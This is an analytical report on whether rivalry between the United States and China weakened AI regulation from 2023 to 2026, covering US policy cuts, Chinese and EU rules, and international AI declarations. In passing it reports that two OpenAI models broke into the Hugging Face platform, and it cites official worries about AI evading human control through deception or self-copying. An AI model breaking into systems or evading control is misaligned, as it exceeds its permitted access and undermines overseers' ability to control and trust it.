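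In 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*. Both sides of the debate over chip export controls say they want to beat China. Amodei argues for tighter controls because China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. Sacks has argued that China would be less likely to build its own chips if it could run its AI on American ones. Nvidia calls the controls "misguided".

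The chip rules could make AI safer only indirectly, if the government used a longer lead for safety work, as Aschenbrenner hopes.

### Other explanations for the cuts

Party ideology explains much of the weakening of US AI rules in 2025. Eleven days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump told agencies in every field to find ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one they issued. The Republican platform criticized Biden's AI rules as left-wing, and Trump's December 2025 order criticized Colorado's in similar terms. Ideology is a weaker explanation for the Senate's 99 to 1 vote and for a Republican president's request that AI companies submit their models for review.

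Company lobbying is harder to separate from the race, because the companies invoke China themselves. Transformer reports that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the Action Plan and used the rivalry to argue for looser copyright rules and more data centres. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the AI race, and its chief executive has said that a "patchwork" of state laws would let China surge ahead. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies that it says would help China gain "global AI superiority".

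Some officials have been sceptical of this argument for years. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One of those officials later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Other officials came from the industry. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, another senior appointee, had been a managing director at Scale AI, whose chief executive took out a full-page advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

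Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, a rival of several of these companies. Advertisements and donations also show what companies wanted without showing whether they got it. The clearest sign of industry influence in a final text is the review window, which was set between the 90 days in the draft and the 14 days that some companies had sought.

The defeat of the ten-year ban suggests that invoking China is not always enough to get a policy passed. The ban's supporters had the China argument, money and a sympathetic president, but almost every senator voted against it. Samm Sacks takes a different view, describing it as an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

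Federalism is the best explanation for that defeat. Governors and legislators of both parties wanted to keep their power to regulate, whatever they thought of China, and the Constitution lets them use it until Congress or a court intervenes. The president, Congress, the courts and the fifty states can pick different levels of safety, whereas some game-theory models treat a country as a single player that picks one.

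### How the predictions fare

The easiest of the four predictions is that officials cite the rival when they cut rules, and it mostly holds. Trump cited foreign competition in his order against state laws, and he named China when he delayed the review of new models. The exception is the repeal of Biden's order, the clearest federal cut. Officials gave other reasons in the text of the repeal and cited the race afterwards.

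The timing fits less well, because none of the main American cuts to rules clearly followed a Chinese breakthrough or a Chinese decision to loosen rules. Officials also opposed rules both when they described the race as close and when they said America was far ahead, which suggests that the state of the race isn't deciding the policy. In January 2025 Sacks argued that burdensome rules were a mistake because the race was so close, and in May 2026 Trump resisted new ones because America had "a very substantial lead".

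The third prediction was that governments would cut rules on frontier AI more than other rules. The binding requirement that Trump repealed in 2025 did apply to frontier models, but he repealed it along with dozens of unrelated measures. The federal campaign then targeted laws on discrimination and fake nudes. Over the same period, three large states added duties for frontier developers, and the White House asked to see the developers' models early. By late 2026, governments in the United States were watching frontier AI more closely than any other part of the industry.

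None of this rules out an effect. Without rivalry with China, Congress might have passed a safety law in 2023, or Newsom might have signed SB 1047, but there is no way to test this. The May 2026 delay was also unusually visible, because a draft leaked and Trump explained his reasons in public, so rivalry may have discouraged other rules without anyone noticing.

The fourth prediction compares countries, so American evidence alone is not enough to test it. That evidence also cannot establish a race to the bottom, which depends on what China did to its own rules.

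## Have China, Europe and other countries loosened their rules?

China kept adding to its AI rules while the US federal government adopted safety rules for frontier AI and then repealed them. The European Union postponed a large part of its AI law in 2026, but it kept the duties for frontier models and began to enforce them.

### What Chinese law requires

China has no general AI law. Instead, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has written rules for one kind of AI service at a time, often with other ministries.

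| In force since | Subject | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Companies register algorithms that could sway public opinion, and let users switch off personal recommendations |
| January 2023 | AI-generated or altered media | Companies label media that could mislead, verify users' identities and have users get consent before editing someone's face or voice |
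| August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public | Companies use lawful training data and keep output in line with "core socialist values"; services that could sway opinion need a security assessment and registration |
| September 2025 | Labels on AI-generated content | Companies add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data, and platforms check what users upload |
| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | The state commits itself to monitoring AI risks and improving ethical rules, with few specific duties for companies |

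In December 2025 the regulator also proposed rules for chatbots that imitate a friend or partner, including a reminder to take a break after two hours.

A technical standard from February 2024 describes the testing behind a registration. A company should write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to the theft of trade secrets, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model should also refuse at least 95% of a second set of questions, which it ought not to answer.

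Most of these duties concern content that reaches the public, and a good part of them involve political censorship. China's rules are strict about such content but do much less about the dangers people usually worry about in an AI race. For example, teaching a model to refuse questions about subversion does little to stop it from hacking a power grid. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company is still developing or uses only internally, which excludes much frontier research.

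### Is China lenient on purpose?

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues that the Chinese rules are weaker than they look because they give the public little protection and mainly signal to companies that the government wants the industry to grow. Abiri quotes Zhang's conclusion that this deliberate leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Zhang also warns that it could leave regulators unprepared for a serious accident.

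The best evidence for this view is how China's generative AI rules changed between the April 2023 draft and the final text that July. According to Abiri, the regulator dropped a requirement for every service to get a licence in advance, along with an unrealistic demand that output be truthful. It kept the registrations, security assessments and political content rules. Reuters called the final rules "far less onerous".

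This change fits the race argument better than most of the American cuts do. The regulator softened its draft within eight months of ChatGPT's release, when Chinese companies were clearly behind. But the Chinese economy was also weak that summer, and the government was trying to win back technology companies after a long crackdown. Abiri admits that officials in Beijing deliberate in private, so scholars have to infer their motives from public statements and differences between drafts.

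Even the softened rules delayed Baidu's chatbot. Registration has since become more routine. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year. This gives Zhang some support, but the total excludes services that failed or never applied, and it doesn't measure how much companies censored their models to pass.

Strict regulation can also help a country compete. In an earlier article that Abiri cites, Zhang argued that Beijing had used its crackdown on internet platforms to push them towards "core technologies" such as AI and driverless cars. If so, Chinese regulators were strict with shopping and delivery apps partly to strengthen China's position in the technology race.

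China's lack of a general AI law is the other possible sign of regulatory chill. China's cabinet listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out of the plan for 2025. Officials may have feared slowing Chinese companies, but they may also have thought it was too early to lock in rules for such a fast-changing technology.

Despite the delay, China still plans to pass an AI law. In July 2026, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) described plans to speed up AI legislation. That November, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China will speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation") reported the same plans and noted that the country still had no unified AI law. In the same week, Chinese lawmakers ratified an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against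 cross-border corruption* (2026).

### Chinese export controls

Rivalry is a more likely motive for China's newest restrictions, which concern exports. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 are AI technologies. The proposal would completely ban the export of 14 of the 40, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

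According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's draft controls would apply when companies install models containing restricted technology abroad, but not when foreign customers use the internet to access a model that stays on the company's own computers. The controls would also exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, which matters because Chinese companies publish many of their best models.

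Officials presented the change as routine management of technology trade, not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). AsiaOne instead describes it as Beijing's latest move to limit transfers of tools it considers vital to its competition with Washington. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the ministries have required companies to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft came out, without waiting for the final list.

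The proposal resembles the American restrictions on chips. Each government has written rules to keep technology from the other, but neither set of rules requires anyone to make a model safer.

### What Europe postponed and what it kept

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the timetable as follows.

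| Duty | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation and social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (enforcement from 2 August 2026) | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
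| Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Support for the changes shrank as they went through the European Parliament. Members adopted their first position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2026). On 16 June, they approved the compromise with the member states by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the right-wing Patriots for Europe refused to support the compromise and that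 French centrists and Socialists largely abstained.

EU member states approved the Omnibus on 29 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the stand-alone high-risk rules would have applied.

The European Union also narrowed several duties:

- **Safety components.** AI that helps to keep a product safe can count as high-risk. The new definition leaves out features that only assist users or improve performance, unless their failure would endanger people or property.
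- **Staff training.** Companies once had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support learning, without guaranteeing any particular level.
- **Machinery.** AI in machines moves from the AI Act to the EU's machinery rules. The Commission must add equivalent safety requirements there by August 2028.
- **Overlapping laws.** By August 2027 the Commission must specify where other product laws already give equal protection, so that companies can skip the matching duties in the AI Act.
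- **Systems already on sale.** A high-risk system that reaches the market before the cut-off date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus makes clear that this exemption also covers units of the same model that the company sells later.

The last of these could have effects that continue after the delay ends. A manufacturer that puts one unit of a product on the market before the deadline can keep selling identical units under the old terms as long as it does not change the design.

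Other parts of the Omnibus are stricter than the original Act. Besides the two new bans, it gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI within very large platforms and search engines. The office can also inspect companies on site. These added powers make it unlikely that the EU meant to free AI companies from supervision.

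### Three explanations for the delay

Lawmakers' official explanation, in the preamble to the Omnibus, is that technical standards, which tell companies how to meet the Act's broad requirements, were late and that countries were slow to set up national authorities. The authorities were indeed late. Member states had until August 2025 to name a single contact point for enforcement, but only eight of the 27 had told the Commission about theirs by March 2026, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the stage of real enforcement").

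The lack of standards explains the delay better than it explains the narrower duties, because it is a good reason to give manufacturers more time but not to relax the requirement on staff training. The final dates suggest that lawmakers did not want an open-ended pause. The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk rules some months after it confirmed that standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the member states made those dates fixed, so the rules are due to start then even if the standards are late again.

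The second explanation is competitiveness. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025) described the move as part of an effort to make the EU more competitive with the United States and China. In July 2025, dozens of large European companies, including Airbus, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, had called for a pause, according to Arab News' *EU bows to pressure on loosening AI, privacy rules* (2025).

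But the EU was loosening rules in many fields at once. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists ten simplification packages since February 2025, in fields including farming, chemicals, cars and food safety. Worry about AI can't have caused most of them. The companies named above are also mainly users of AI, and they care about the cost of compliance rather than who builds the first superintelligence. This is closer to ordinary competition over business costs than to a race for strategic power.

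American pressure is the hardest of the three to assess. A senior EU official told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration over changes to the Act. Other officials feared that Trump might cut off weapons or intelligence for Ukraine, or start a trade war. American companies were also pressing for changes. *What's Driving the EU's AI Act Shake-Up?* (Besliu, 2025) describes a campaign by a trade association whose members include Apple, Meta and Amazon.

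The Commission denied that Washington had influenced it, and its chief spokeswoman said work on simplification began before Trump took office, Arab News reports. A 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, partly supports this account. In it, he warned that the EU's data rules could hamper AI innovation by European companies. The idea therefore had European roots, but American pressure may still have affected how far the Commission went.

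If fear of losing an ally's protection or trade did lead to looser rules, then a stronger government pushed a weaker one, which is not a race to the bottom. The preamble to the Omnibus mentions neither the United States nor China.

### Europe starts to police frontier models

The Omnibus did not defer the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out. The companies that signed the July 2025 appeal had asked for a pause on those duties too. The main change in this area was a minor one that removed the Commission's power to formally approve the code of practice developers can follow to show that they comply.

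The EU's AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document how their models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale harm, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

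Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter that urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Its signatories complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

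The Commission may struggle to check those declarations. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post, 高 reports. Some governments seem to have kept their labour laws but enforced them weakly. Europe could do the same with its rules on frontier AI, without a vote, by leaving that unit understaffed.

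### Britain, South Korea and Japan

Britain is the clearest case of regulatory chill outside the United States. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised to legislate on "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration and worried about making Britain less attractive to AI companies. The concern was again investment and relations with Washington rather than China. The bill had not appeared by the end of 2025.

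South Korea, by contrast, has added rules. Its legislature passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, for example in health care or lending. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in Biden's repealed order, must assess and reduce those models' risks. The law draws partly on the EU's Act, which makes it a modest example of the Brussels effect. South Korea adopted it despite badly wanting to be a leading AI power. But the maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

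Japan's AI law of May 2025 imposes no fines. It sets up a national AI strategy, asks companies to cooperate and lets the government investigate harmful cases and give advice. Abiri cites it in a footnote as a sign that governments beyond America and China use competition as an argument against regulation. The law puts promotion first, but Japan had few binding AI rules to give up, so it introduced light rules rather than loosening existing ones. The same footnote also cites a restriction on AI use: India's finance ministry asked its employees not to use tools such as ChatGPT.

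### Why counting laws misleads

A simple count of AI laws shows no sign of a race to the bottom. Stanford's AI Index for 2024 searched the legislation of 128 countries for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and found that 32 of them had passed a total of 148 laws containing it between 2016 and 2023.

Counting the laws that mention AI doesn't measure how strict they are, because a law can mention AI in order to fund it, teach it in schools or restrict it. The AI Act counts as one law, and so does the Omnibus that postponed much of it. Japan's law, which has no penalties, would count the same as South Korea's. The count might leave out China's generative AI rules, because government agencies issued them rather than the legislature. It would also leave out the bill that British ministers held back. To compare strictness, researchers would have to check what each law requires, whom it applies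 to, when it takes effect, what the penalties are and whether anyone enforces it.

### Divergence, with some chill

China has not responded to American deregulation by loosening its own rules. In March 2025, two months after Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese authorities issued their labelling rules. Their clearest loosening came in July 2023, when the Biden administration was moving towards more oversight of AI, so American deregulation can't have prompted it, though an American technical lead may have.

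The European Commission proposed its delay ten months after the American repeal. That timing fits the argument that an AI race weakens safety rules, but complaints about the European rules began before the repeal, and unprepared authorities would have caused problems whatever the United States did.

Governments did not loosen rules on frontier AI more than rules on other AI. In Europe, lawmakers postponed rules on hiring software and medical devices but kept the duties for the most advanced models on schedule. One reason may be that few European companies build such models, so there is less domestic lobbying against those duties. China is harder to judge because none of its rules in the table was written mainly for frontier models. The government therefore had little to loosen, and fear of falling behind could be one reason it had not written more.

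The countries most engaged in the race did not loosen their rules the most. The EU and Britain have little prospect of overtaking America or China, yet the EU postponed more of its binding AI law than China did, and Britain shelved its AI bill. This suggests that the wish to attract investment and stay on good terms with Washington weakened AI rules outside the United States more than any hope of winning did.

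So far, countries' rules have mostly diverged. China controls content and, increasingly, exports, Europe supervises frontier models while giving other developers more time, and Japan relies on advice. Regulatory chill is fairly well documented in Britain and plausible in China. This picture could still change, depending mainly on whether China's general law covers the dangers of frontier models and whether the EU ever uses its power to take an unsafe model off the market.

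## What governments have signed on civilian AI

Countries could still agree on a shared minimum even as their own AI rules diverge. Governments have signed many documents on civilian AI since 2019, but nearly all are declarations. The table compares five of the best known.

| Text | Date | Signers | US | China | Legal force | Most concrete promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019 | 42 countries at first | Yes | No | None | Gather evidence on how well governments carry out the principles |
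| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | None | Meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | None | Propose, before the next summit, thresholds at which a frontier model's risks become severe |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes | None | Create a network of observatories on AI and jobs |
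| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | None | Share testing tools and benchmarks through a "Trusted AI Commons" |

The number of endorsements of the New Delhi declaration grew after the summit. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported 88 on 21 February, and *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, from the Indian government information portal Vikaspedia, later gave 91. Both totals include international organisations.

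### How the texts changed

Under the OECD's principles, governments and developers should make AI fair, transparent, secure and accountable. The principles cover every kind of AI and do not single out frontier models. China is not an OECD member, but in June 2019 it endorsed a version adapted by the G20 group of large economies. The OECD's definition of an AI system may have mattered more than the principles, since the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty both use it with few changes.

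At Bletchley, governments focused on frontier models, which they agreed could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They also agreed that the companies building these models had a particular responsibility to test them, but they set no limits and did not define how much testing was enough. The United States and China both signed this description of the danger, and they have rarely signed a common one since. The British hosts also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and its first full edition came out in January 2025.

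The Seoul statement is the most specific of the five. Ministers named the AI abilities that worried them, such as helping terrorists obtain chemical or biological weapons, or evading human control through deception or self-copying. They also said they would work on thresholds for severe risk in time for the next summit. Sixteen companies made their own safety pledges in Seoul. A smaller group of ten countries and the EU promised that their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would cooperate. That promise led to an international network of institutes in November 2024. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement and is not in the network.

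The Paris statement contains no thresholds. Its short passage on safety praises the two earlier summits, notes the voluntary commitments made there, and promises more work on transparency and on the integrity of information. Most of the text is about access to AI, jobs, market concentration and energy use. The summits' names also shifted away from safety, from Britain's "AI Safety Summit" to France's "AI Action Summit" and India's "AI Impact Summit".

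The New Delhi summit was the first in the series held in the Global South, according to Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Its declaration has seven pillars, or "chakras", which include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science and training. One pillar covers secure and trusted AI, but it relies on voluntary measures led by industry. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes all the principles as voluntary. The summit also promoted investment. India's technology minister said the country had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX.

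The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while attention to catastrophic risk shrank. The newer signatories' priorities explain much of this change more simply than the AI race does. Few of them have companies that build frontier models, so their governments have more reason to worry about access to computing power, or about models that work badly in local languages, than about how an American laboratory tests its next system. Host governments also write the first drafts, and France and India both wanted to attract AI investment.

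### Why America and Britain refused to sign in Paris

At the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that nobody would win the future through "hand-wringing about safety". His four aims were to keep American AI the world's standard, avoid rules that could kill the industry, keep AI free of ideological bias, and make it good for workers.

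He warned that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would protect the public or the company. This concern has some merit, because testing and certification cost newcomers more than incumbents in other industries, as happened with American cement plants after 1990. He also complained that Europe's privacy and online content laws burden American companies, especially small ones.

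The Paris statement imposed no rules, so opposition to regulation was a weak reason not to sign it. Vance also claimed to want to avoid market concentration, which was one of the statement's priorities. The US government never published a detailed list of objections. The new administration most likely refused to sign because it disliked the statement's general emphasis on inclusion, sustainability and international governance.

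Vance alluded to rivalry with China in the speech without naming the country. He warned governments that authoritarian states export cheap, subsidised technology, and that partnering with such a state would let it into their information infrastructure. He was mainly advising them on whose AI to buy. He did not argue that America had to drop safety rules because China had dropped its own, and China signed the statement he rejected.

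Britain gave a different reason for refusing to sign. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder national security questions. By this account, Britain found the text too weak, whereas Vance had attacked rules as too strong. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits its explanation. Many people suspected that Britain was simply following Washington. Downing Street denied this, but the suspicion was reasonable because ministers had reportedly delayed their AI bill to stay in line with Washington.

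Both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later. At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, repeated that the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it sets no binding rules.

### A treaty that has not taken effect

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI is the only treaty so far that sets general rules for AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join.

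Governments that ratify the convention must:

- make sure that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law
- give people enough information to challenge AI decisions that significantly affect their rights, and somewhere to complain
- assess the risks of AI systems before and during use, and consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights
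- report on what they have done within two years, and regularly after that.

For other private companies, each government can either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". This choice was a compromise with the United States and several other countries, which had wanted the treaty to cover only the public sector. According to declarations in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*), Norway will apply the principles to private companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act.

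The exemptions matter more for an AI race. Governments do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities are supposed to comply with international law. The treaty also excludes national defence, as well as research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. A company could train a dangerous model and run it internally without the treaty applying. China's rules on generative AI have the same gap. The more governments describe leadership in AI as a matter of national security, the more civilian projects they could exempt.

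The treaty takes effect at least three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe. That ratification covers the EU's 27 member states but counts as only one of the five, and it doesn't count toward the three because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. Even if the other four ratifications all arrived in December 2026, the treaty could not take effect before April 2027.

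The EU had the least to change of any signatory because it already had the AI Act. About ten weeks after ratifying the treaty, it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. The delay broke no obligation, because the treaty was not in force, but it shows how little ratification constrained the EU.

China has not signed the treaty. The United States signed it under Biden, but a signature commits a government to very little until it ratifies. US ratification normally requires approval by two-thirds of the Senate, and the current administration has shown no interest in seeking it.

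### What the United Nations has built

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a non-binding Chinese one on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. Despite their rivalry, the United States and China co-sponsored each other's resolutions, and both passed without a vote. In September UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which is also non-binding. Secretary-General António Guterres calls it the first universal agreement on governing AI, according to the United Nations.

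A further resolution, in August 2025, created two bodies that deal only with civilian AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish assessments without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting at which every member state can speak.

Guterres announced the panel's membership at the New Delhi summit, UN India reports. The General Assembly had approved the list days earlier by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, whereas governments had reached consensus in 2024. The panel can't regulate anything, so Washington was opposing the idea of the UN judging the science.

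In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, through misuse or on its own, and that it was advancing faster than governments could adapt, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. A later brief, published the day before a UN safety summit in Barbados in November, reported that models perform much worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. It urged countries to test AI systems in their own languages, which even a government with no AI industry could do.

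The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly that autumn, compared with three in 2017. The increase shows that more leaders are talking about AI, but not that they have agreed on anything.

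### A Chinese organisation and two European appeals

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation. China had proposed it a year earlier, but no country had formally announced that it would join before the signing. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

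The founding agreement is a treaty, which China's legislature has since ratified. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reports that the organisation will promote cooperation and help to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". The article mentions no limits on what members may build and no inspections, so the treaty may be binding without demanding much. China presents the organisation mainly as a way to share the benefits of AI with the Global South.

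Guterres attended the signing, which suggests that the UN does not regard the new body as a competitor. According to UN News' *Guterres* (2026), he told a conference in Shanghai the next day that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI for everyone. His hosts could take that as criticism of Washington, although it also applies to any organisation led by one great power.

Two European initiatives that autumn dealt more directly with the dangers of AI. In September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Neither country is a leading AI developer, so the call depends on persuading others. It had some success at the Barbados summit, where participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit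 on AI Safety*, a Finnish minister said afterwards that participants had heeded the call.

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it that day with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). They promised outside testing of models "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

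The Paris Call brings governments and companies together in one text, whereas in Seoul they signed separate ones. Its promise of incident alerts is also more useful than most promises in the summit declarations. Governments and companies can learn from another laboratory's accident only if they hear about it, and European officials found out from a blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

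### How many countries signed in San Francisco?

Pax Silica is the largest American-led initiative on AI. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Reported numbers of signatories vary widely, mostly because the counts refer to three separate documents.

| Document | Date | Subject | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
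| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | General principles on supply chains | 25 by August 2026 |
| Joint statement on AI policy | June 2026 | Growth, access to AI and light regulation | 35 countries and regions |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | Protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure | 10 |

The first figure is from ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, and the second from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan.

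Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on the State Department's announcement, lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The caption on the department's photograph of the ceremony, published with Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), gives the same ten names. Some of the confusion over the number comes from Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026), which reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later. That would have made 14 signatories, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply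 Chains* (2026) still counted ten on 3 December.

The ten governments agreed to work out together which technologies and infrastructure they need to protect. They are worried about theft, illicit transfers, and hostile control of infrastructure such as ports, power grids and communications networks. They also proposed five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation" policy and one on security. It is unclear how they will pay for all of this, and Bureaucracy Times raises questions about the financing and monitoring of a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama.

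The declaration protects AI technology from rivals, much as American chip controls and China's draft export controls do, but it doesn't make AI models safer to use. It might improve safety indirectly if it kept thieves from stealing dangerous models, though the signatories' stated concern is the security of their economies and supply chains.

The June statement has had less attention, but it bears more directly on whether the race weakens rules. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI. This agreement therefore favours lighter rules, whereas critics of the race usually hope that an international agreement will stop governments from weakening their rules. The statement is not binding, and many of the countries that signed may have had no strict AI rules to weaken.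 But a minister who wants to weaken a bill can now cite it, as ministers elsewhere might cite Bletchley to defend one.

### Guterres's one-year deadline

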